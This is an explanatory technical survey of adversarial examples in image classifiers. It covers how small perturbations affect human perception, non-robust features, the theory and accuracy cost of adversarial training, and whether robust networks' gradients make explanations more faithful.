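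On very small pictures, the usual attacks change some people's answers. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 network that classified 7,371 of 10,000 perturbed images correctly (73.71%, the top score on RobustBench). Three people then classified the 2,629 images that had fooled it, and did 25% worse than on the unperturbed versions. The researchers estimated human accuracy on all 10,000 at 90.46%, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right. This implies that the three people averaged about 64% on the images they saw. The researchers classed 727 of those 2,629 images as invalid, presumably because the original object was no longer recognisable.

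*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives preliminary examples of perturbations that change what people see, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. People overwhelmingly called one perturbed image of a house a road, and consistently saw a perturbed image of the sea as a mountain. In such cases, the perturbation can't be assumed to leave the true label unchanged. If nearly everyone sees a road, a network that outputs "road" hasn't clearly made a mistake, and may be using a feature that people use too.

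### A slight pull towards the wrong answer

A perturbation might influence people slightly even if it leaves their answers unchanged. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues made the task harder by showing 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of high-contrast noise that interrupt visual processing. The participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed perturbations of up to 32 steps to fool ten networks at once. Each network had an extra layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does.

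As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation kept its size and general appearance, but it changed fewer than 1.5% of the predictions of two test networks, which the upright version fooled 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) seems to report the same experiment, and puts the increase in people's errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

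In another condition, neither of the two answers offered was correct. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time in all three groups of images, which suggests that the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

The effect doesn't depend entirely on time pressure. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They concede that changes as large as 32 steps might simply cover up parts of the picture that people need.

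Their main experiments avoided this problem by using changes of only 2 to 16 steps, again with no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side. Networks had perturbed one copy towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. In some blocks of trials, people were asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Extra sharpness or distortion in one copy can't explain the result, because people's choice depended on the question.

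Averaged over all four perturbation sizes, people's answers matched the networks' about 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With changes of just 2 steps, they matched 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect (0.18 standard deviations). People would reach 52% if they noticed something relevant in 4% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. The answers of a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations matched 85.3% of the time, about eighteen times as far above chance as people's answers at 2 steps.

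These experiments are good evidence that perturbations made for networks can influence people without changing what they would call the object. They are weaker evidence that people use non-robust features, because a small perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust features, as Goh found, and such slight changes have unusually large influence when people choose between two nearly identical pictures.

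A further experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, with 396 people, supports this alternative. It compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a self-attention network, which relies somewhat more on shape. People usually judged the self-attention network's images to look more like the target class. Their preference correlated weakly (0.16) with the number of edges in the perturbation. They may have been responding to slight changes in visible contours, which people already use to recognise objects.

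### Guessing the machine's answer

People might be able to recognise a pattern even if it hardly affects what they normally see. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some odd pictures and asked them to guess the labels. In one variant, people labelled the pictures themselves. The eight experiments had 1,800 participants in total.

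Five of the eight experiments used "fooling" images, which are abstract patterns that a network labels as objects with high confidence. One was a round golden blob labelled as a bagel. The other three used handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading surfaces. In each experiment, between 81% and 98% of participants did better than chance.

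Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that this way of scoring makes the agreement look much stronger than it was. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, someone who matched the network on only two pictures counted as agreeing with it. They calculated that blindfolded people would have scored 45% this way. They then rescored the results as the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

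| Pictures and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, match to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Digits with altered pixels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 73.5% | 50% |
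| Objects with misleading surfaces | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but Dujmović and colleagues think this mostly reflects superficial resemblance, such as colour or curvature. To test this, they showed people ten fooling images with four possible labels for each. One image showed a fluorescent orange curve that the network called a volcano. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted the image ("lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve), agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance is 25%. The network had chosen its labels from 1,000 options with over 99% confidence.

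People also saw new static-like images made to fool two ImageNet networks. They matched these images to the networks' labels no better than chance, and no single image was matched significantly more often than chance. Another test used 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. When the competing labels fitted the pictures, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than they would have by guessing. People therefore do not necessarily recognise the patterns that many networks share.

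The results with the new scoring and the competing labels are convincing evidence that people were mostly narrowing down the options rather than seeing the object. However, neither paper tested small perturbations spread across a whole photograph, the kind that matters most for non-robust features. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous panda picture, even with only two labels to choose from. They suggest that this may be due to the limits of the eye and early vision rather than to how people recognise objects.

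Dujmović and colleagues think people can see many of the relevant patterns but ignore them. They cite an experiment in which every picture in a CIFAR-10 class had one pixel that indicated the class. Networks learned to classify the pictures by that pixel and ignored everything else. A person can see such a pixel, but would probably classify the picture by the object.

### What the eye leaves out

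People see fine detail well only in a region about 5 degrees across at the centre of the visual field. The pictures in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment were 14.2 degrees wide, so people who kept their eyes on the centre saw only about a tenth of each picture at full resolution. This limit matters when a picture appears for 63 milliseconds, which is too short for people to move their eyes. It doesn't explain why people can ignore perturbations in ordinary viewing, when they have time to look around.

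A pattern also needs enough contrast for people to see it. In a mid-grey patch with a pixel value of 128, moving alternate pixels up and down by 1 step (1/255) gives a contrast of 0.8%, and moving them by 8 steps gives 6.3%, if we treat pixel values as brightness. In their survey, Redgrave and Czajka used a picture perturbed by 1 step to warn participants that the changes could be hard to spot, and one perturbed by 8 steps to show a highly perturbed picture. Low contrast may explain why people ignore a perturbation of 1/255. It is a poorer explanation at 8/255, where the changes are often visible, yet standard networks' perturbations hardly change what people call the object.

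Dujmović and colleagues add that some attacks fool networks with obvious changes, such as different colours or an unusual pose. Failure to see the changes can't explain why people still recognise those objects.

People also depend on a narrow range of detail. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people to name objects in grey, low-contrast photographs, with no time limit. They added noise to one band of spatial frequencies at a time and measured how much it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise is enough, people must rely on that band. People relied on a band one octave wide, at around 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a pattern at these frequencies repeats every 4 to 8 pixels.

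All 76 networks tested used a wider band of spatial frequencies than people do, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise outside the human band can therefore impair a network's recognition without impairing people's. An example is a chessboard pattern of single pixels, which repeats every 2 pixels. The difference in bandwidth can't explain why people also withstand perturbations inside the human band.

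A narrow band doesn't seem to be what makes a network robust, either. In Subramanian and colleagues' results, more adversarial training made ResNet-50s more robust but also widened their bands, although the paper suggests that narrowing a network's band might help.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*. They started with networks trained to classify pictures and also to imitate recorded human brain activity, which makes networks more robust. The more robust of these networks were also more sensitive to perturbations in the human band (rank correlation 0.98). Shao and colleagues then trained other networks on pictures partly scrambled outside the human band, to make them depend on it. These networks came to rely more on the band but were less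 robust than ordinary ones. Encouraging networks to use only the coarsest detail, below 3.5 cycles per image, improved robustness slightly at best.

So the human band probably protects people from some very fine noise but isn't the main source of their stability. It is also unclear where the visual system loses the rest of a perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment in which early visual areas responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise, so the eye must pass on at least part of the pattern. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) describes the effect of such targeted patterns on later areas that respond to faces, bodies and places as still unknown.

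### Pictures that only a network finds alike

People also notice large changes that networks ignore. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity at one stage of a network as a natural photograph did. The network gives the resulting image, called a model metamer, the same label as the photograph, but the two need not look alike.

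About 20 people in each experiment sorted these images into 16 categories. They did well on images matched at a network's early stages, but their accuracy was close to chance on images matched at the last stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the first two experiments. A picture that people can't recognise can therefore produce almost the same internal description in a network as the original photograph does.

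Adversarial training made the images easier for people to recognise, though they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random noise of the same size didn't help, and neither did training on pictures repainted to reduce the influence of texture. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, however, robustness was not significantly correlated with how recognisable the images were (correlation 0.31).

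Part of this mismatch is specific to individual networks. When people couldn't recognise an image made from one network, other networks usually had trouble recognising it too, so such images reflect the peculiarities of single networks more than a general difference between people and machines.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) also found poor agreement between people and robust networks. Sixty people judged images made with pairs of networks, and their answers matched those of each of four robust networks between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Other viewers' answers predicted people's answers at least 85% of the time, so people weren't answering at random.

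The four scores average exactly 50%, as they would if the two networks in each pair always disagreed, so that every human answer matched one and contradicted the other. In that case, the average doesn't measure how often robust networks agree with people on ordinary pictures. The results do show that none of the four networks predicted human judgments better than the others, and that each could confidently disagree with people.

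### Degree or kind?

If people and networks differed only in sensitivity, people should recognise the patterns in a perturbation once the contrast is high enough. This seems to happen with perturbations made using robust networks. In Gaziv and colleagues' study, viewers increasingly saw the intended animal as the perturbation budget grew, so the difference here is largely one of sensitivity.

With standard networks, more contrast doesn't seem to help people perceive what the perturbation changes. The same viewers kept seeing the original animal even at changes of about 20 steps per value. Elsayed and colleagues write that people find no meaningful structure in the panda perturbation even after magnifying it, and Dujmović and colleagues' participants could not interpret clearly visible static. Some patterns that standard networks respond to therefore appear to differ in kind from those people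 recognise, at least without practice.

Even if people can perceive some of what a perturbation changes, it doesn't follow that they can perceive non-robust features. The panda perturbation and the static images were each made for a single network, so they may owe much of their effect to bugs in that network, which people have no reason to recognise. A better test would magnify perturbations known to carry information about real photographs, such as those in the fixed relabelled set, until they are easy to see.

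People would also need time to learn the patterns. A network sees thousands of labelled examples during training, whereas people in these experiments see the patterns for the first time. If people could learn to name objects from the magnified patterns, their difference from networks would be partly due to experience. Zhou and Firestone found that people got better at matching static images to labels over just eight trials. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so people may have improved by ruling out the ones they had already chosen.

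## What training against perturbations does to features and explanations

Standard training rewards a feature for predicting the label on ordinary images, whether or not a small perturbation can reverse it. Adversarial training replaces the average loss on ordinary images with the average of the worst loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big] .$$

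Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice PGD approximates it.

### Why a reversible feature loses its weight

Ilyas and colleagues explain the effect with a simple loss, minus the true label times the classifier's total score. For a classifier with one feature and a positive weight *w*, the standard loss is −*wρ*, where ρ is the feature's usefulness, so a larger weight lowers the loss when ρ is positive. The adversarial loss is −*wR*, where *R* is the feature's robust usefulness. In the table of cats and ships, furriness had a ρ of 0.6, and its *R* is −0.1 if the adversary can shift each score by up to 0.7. The adversarial loss is then +0.1*w*, which is lowest when the weight is zero. A negative weight doesn't help either, because furriness would then count as evidence for "ship", which is wrong on average even without an attack.

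When a model uses several features, adversarial training may leave some weight on two non-robust ones if no single perturbation can reverse both at once. Ilyas and colleagues therefore say that adversarial training discourages non-robust *combinations* of features.

For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation lowers *y* times the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of weight on a pixel raises *y* times the score by that pixel's correlation with the label, on average, but lets the perturbation lower it by ε. The pixel is therefore worth using only if its correlation is larger than ε. In the artificial data with 10,000 weak pixels, a unit of weight on a weak pixel adds 0.03 on average, and the perturbation subtracts 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier on those data gives the weak pixels no weight.

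### Fives and sevens

They looked for the same threshold in real images by training two linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s in MNIST. One used standard training and the other used adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. They then compared each pixel's weight with its correlation with the label. Unlike the standard classifier, the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation and relied on a small number of strongly correlated ones.

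On the training images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from about 14% to 76%. (The published test results for the robust classifier are 70.05% without an attack and 74.65% with one. The worst perturbation can't raise accuracy, so at least one of these must be a misprint.)

Tsipras and colleagues also made a classifier robust without adversarial training. They ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and ran standard training on only the top ones. With few pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding less correlated pixels raised its standard accuracy but made it less robust. This is the stronger evidence, because only the available pixels changed. The experiment is hard to repeat with photographs, where the label depends on combinations of pixels and nobody has a list of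 features to choose from.

### Narrow directions count for less

Theorem 2 of Ilyas and colleagues describes the effect of adversarial training in their model of two bell-shaped clouds. The standard learner there weights the pixels by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so a direction in which the data vary little gets a large weight. Against an adversary with an ℓ2 budget, the robust learner still finds the true class centres, $\mu_r = \mu_*$, but it learns a different covariance. For some $\varepsilon_0 > 0$ and every ε in $[0, \varepsilon_0)$,

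$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma_* + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_* + \tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}, \qquad \Omega\Big(\tfrac{1+\varepsilon^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{1/2}+\varepsilon^{3/2}}\Big)\le\lambda\le O\Big(\tfrac{1+\varepsilon^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{1/2}}\Big) .$$

Ω and O mean "at least" and "at most", up to constant factors. For small budgets, 1/λ is roughly proportional to √ε. When the budget is zero, 1/λ is also zero and the formula gives the true covariance $\Sigma_*$. As the budget grows, the identity matrix *I*, which has the same variance in every direction, makes up more of the blend, so the robust learner overestimates the variance in the narrow directions.

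The table shows how much this matters by applying the formula to the two coordinates from the earlier example, with values of 1/λ picked for illustration. One coordinate had class centres at ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other had centres at ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

| 1/λ | Weight on wide coordinate | Weight on narrow coordinate | Standard accuracy | Flip point (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
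| 0 (standard training) | 1 | 250 | over 99.9999% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 8.2 | 96.5% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 86.7% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 84.7% | 0.99 |

By the third row, the classifier's score is seven times as hard to reverse, but the classifier has lost most of the accuracy that came from the narrow coordinate. The theorem covers a slightly relaxed version of the problem that becomes exact only as the number of dimensions grows, so an example with two coordinates can only illustrate it.

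The narrow coordinate's weight shrinks here without reaching zero, unlike the weights of the weak MNIST pixels. The choice of norm probably explains much of the difference. In a linear classifier, training against ℓ∞ perturbations penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to push small weights to exactly zero. Training against ℓ2 perturbations penalises the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which mostly shrinks small weights without eliminating them.

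### The trade-off theorem

Tsipras and colleagues prove that on their artificial data no training method can avoid losing accuracy. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of at least 2η. In this theorem δ is an error rate, not a perturbation. As before, *p* is how often the strong pixel matches the label, and η is how far each weak pixel leans towards it.

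With *p* = 0.95, the factor in front of δ is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong pixel reaches it.

The figure of 19% comes from counting conflicts between the two kinds of pixel. Out of 10,000 ordinary images, the strong pixel is wrong on 500, while the weak pixels, taken together, point to the correct label. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it can follow the strong pixel in at most 100 of these 500 conflicts, or 20%. The adversary then shifts the weak pixels until they look exactly like those of the other class. Now 9,500 images contain a conflict, and the strong pixel is right in all of them. These conflicts look the same as the ordinary ones, so the classifier still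 follows the strong pixel at most 20% of the time and gets at most 1,900 of the 10,000 images right. It could do better on the other 500 images only by going against both kinds of pixel, which would add more errors on ordinary images than it removed on these.

More training data wouldn't help, because the argument covers every possible classifier.

### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The bound depends on the strong pixel sometimes being wrong and no other robust feature making up for it. If *p* were 1, a classifier could use that pixel alone and be perfectly accurate with or without an attack. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier and adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes suggest that such a classifier could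 exist for those photographs too. If it does, robust networks lose accuracy on them because of limits in the training method, the architecture or the amount of data.

The drop in standard accuracy also depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues measured 99.31% standard accuracy after standard training and 99.36% after adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. With very few training images, adversarial training even improved standard accuracy, probably because the perturbed images served as extra examples. On CIFAR-10, however, standard accuracy fell steadily as the perturbations grew.

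| ℓ∞ budget in training and testing | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 92.20% | 0.00% at 8/255 |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Leaving half of each training batch unperturbed didn't avoid this trade-off. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

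### The cost today

The best networks now do much better than this. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from the RobustBench leaderboard. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, which used a sample of 1,000 images. MeanSparse is an operation that researchers add to a network after adversarial training.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
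|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The second network had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under a stronger attack. The 62.12% for the same method on ImageNet may be too high for the same reason.

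RobustBench also lists a standard network with 94.78% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and no robust accuracy. The top robust network's standard accuracy is only about one percentage point lower, but this gap isn't a fair measure of the accuracy lost to robust training, because the robust network is much larger and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. The best standard networks reach 99.5%.

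Bunzel compared robust networks with standard ones of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. These averages include old and weak robust networks, which makes the accuracy gap look larger than it is for the best ones. But many of the ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, which makes the gap on ImageNet look smaller.

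Some of the remaining loss of accuracy probably comes from the training methods. *Generalist++* (2025) raised a ResNet-50's standard accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. Ordinary adversarial training had therefore not reached the best possible compromise between the two.

### Fewer features to store

Adversarially trained networks also seem to have less superposition, and in August 2026 Elimadi tested whether this is because they drop non-robust features.

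Elimadi used small networks like those of Gorton and Lewis, which reconstruct 100 features from 20 neurons. In adversarial training, half of the loss came from ordinary inputs and half from perturbed ones. In the main test, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity (how rarely each feature is active). At the two sparsest levels, the networks with standard training dropped none.

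The match is perfect, but the set-up made that likely. The perturbations could be as large as a tenth of the average input's ℓ2 norm, or roughly 1. Weak features are never larger than 0.2, so a perturbation could outweigh any of them. Elimadi also left out very low and very high levels of sparsity, where the number of dropped features differs little between the two kinds of training.

The task has no labels either, so "non-robust" here describes a faint feature rather than one whose correlation with a label can be reversed. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the original definition. The experiment supports the idea that a network saves space by dropping features it can't protect, but it needs to be repeated on image classifiers. Elimadi leaves open whether less superposition would make those classifiers easier to interpret.

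### Gradients that look like objects

The gradient of the loss can be displayed as a picture showing which pixels would change the loss most if altered slightly. Tsipras and colleagues found that these pictures looked like noise for networks with standard training, but followed the edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained networks. The researchers had only clipped extreme gradient values and rescaled the rest. Mouton and colleagues show the same contrast on a CT slice of a kidney.

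Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with far larger perturbations than those used in training. On the nine-group version of ImageNet, they allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 40, compared with 1 in training. Attacking a robust network often produced an image that looked like another class, while attacking a standard network produced the original image with noise on it.

Ilyas and colleagues derive a version of this in the model of two clouds. The gradient of a linear classifier points along its list of weights. Their Theorem 3 compares this direction with μ, which points from the midpoint to one of the class centres:

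$$\min_{\mu}\,\cos(a_r,\mu) \;>\; \min_{\mu}\,\cos(a,\mu) .$$

The standard classifier's weight vector is *a*, and the robust classifier's is $a_r$. The cosine is of the angle between the weight vector and μ, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. The minimum is over all positions of the class centres, so the theorem shows only that the worst case improves. For the variances in the two-coordinate example, the worst cosine is 0.04 after standard training and 0.55 after robust training with 1/λ = 0.1.

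In this model, the alignment of the gradient and the robustness of the classifier are almost the same quantity. The flip point under an ℓ2 budget is $a\cdot\mu/\|a\|$, and dividing it by the length of μ gives the cosine of the angle between a and μ. In the two-coordinate example, μ has length almost exactly 1, so the flip points in the table, from 0.10 to 0.99, are also the cosines. The more directly the gradient points from one class to the other, the larger the perturbation an adversary needs to reverse the score.

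### Can an explanation be both faithful and readable?

Many methods for explaining a classifier's answer highlight the important pixels in the image. The raw gradient of a standard network looks like noise, so some methods smooth it or favour patterns that people find natural. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these changes hide features the network uses. In their view, an explanation can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people if the network relies on non-robust features, because a faithful explanation would have to include those features and people can't make sense of them.

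The two-coordinate example shows how misleading a readable explanation can be. Suppose people can see the wide coordinate but not the narrow one, and an explanation shows only what people can see. For the standard classifier, the wide coordinate contributes 1 of the 26 points in the average score, so the explanation leaves out 96% of the evidence. When 1/λ is 0.1, the wide coordinate contributes 90%, and the same explanation is nearly right. Adversarial training therefore changes the classifier so that the readable explanation fits it better.

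People can understand a non-robust feature from a description even if they could never spot it in the picture, so the weakest step in the argument is the claim that they can't make sense of such features. The camera flaw in the earlier example is a difference of two steps between neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky, which a small perturbation can reverse. Yet the explanation "this network recognises planes by a flaw in the camera" is faithful, easy to understand and useful to whoever collected the photographs. People can likewise understand a slight difference in average blueness without being able to see it.

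Many non-robust features may also respond to small parts of visible objects, as Springer and colleagues proposed under the name "entanglement". An explanation that highlights a dog's nose would then correctly locate the evidence but might give the wrong idea of what the network detects there.

Smoothing may also remove things that were never useful features. Even an untrained network has gradients that grow with image size, and Crawford and colleagues found that many very small successful perturbations exploit bugs in a single network. Some of the noise in a standard network's gradient may therefore have little to do with why the network is accurate, though it still matters for predicting how the network would respond to an attack.

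A partial explanation can still be faithful if the person giving it acknowledges what is missing. For example, if removing the fine detail from a picture lowers the network's confidence in "dog" from 90% to 40%, an experimenter can report that much of the confidence depended on fine detail that nobody has identified. The argument of Ilyas and colleagues is convincing about pictures that show only what people already recognise, but much less convincing as a limit on every kind of explanation.

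### Making the features visible

Sparse autoencoders could help show what these features are. They break a layer's activity into a long list of candidate features. Gorton and Lewis used them in 2025, and Elimadi suggests using them to look for dropped features in real networks. Researchers could measure how useful each candidate is with and without an attack, then look at the pictures that most activate the fragile ones to test directly whether people can make sense of those features.

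Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that networks trained to resist very small perturbations had features that overlapped with those of every standard network they tested, whereas standard networks often shared little with one another. If the gradients of such a slightly robust network are easier to read, they might also reveal some of the features standard networks use. But even slight adversarial training would remove the most fragile features first, so this approach would probably miss them.

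### What object-like gradients don't prove

A gradient describes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in the image, not what led to the answer. A linear classifier's score has the same gradient on every image, so a picture of that gradient looks the same for a cat and a ship. Multiplying each weight by the value of its pixel shows what contributed to a particular answer.

A network with object-like gradients may still use features that a perturbation can reverse. The top CIFAR-10 network loses 20 percentage points of accuracy when attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255, the limit used in its training. Adversarial training gives no direct protection against perturbations above that limit.

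They also don't show that the network sorts pictures into classes as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested 17 robust ImageNet networks on 1,008 generated pictures designed to make other robust networks disagree. On average, a network agreed with a person's answer 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people significantly more often. The pictures were unusually difficult, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near its training photographs, and these pictures could be far from any of them.
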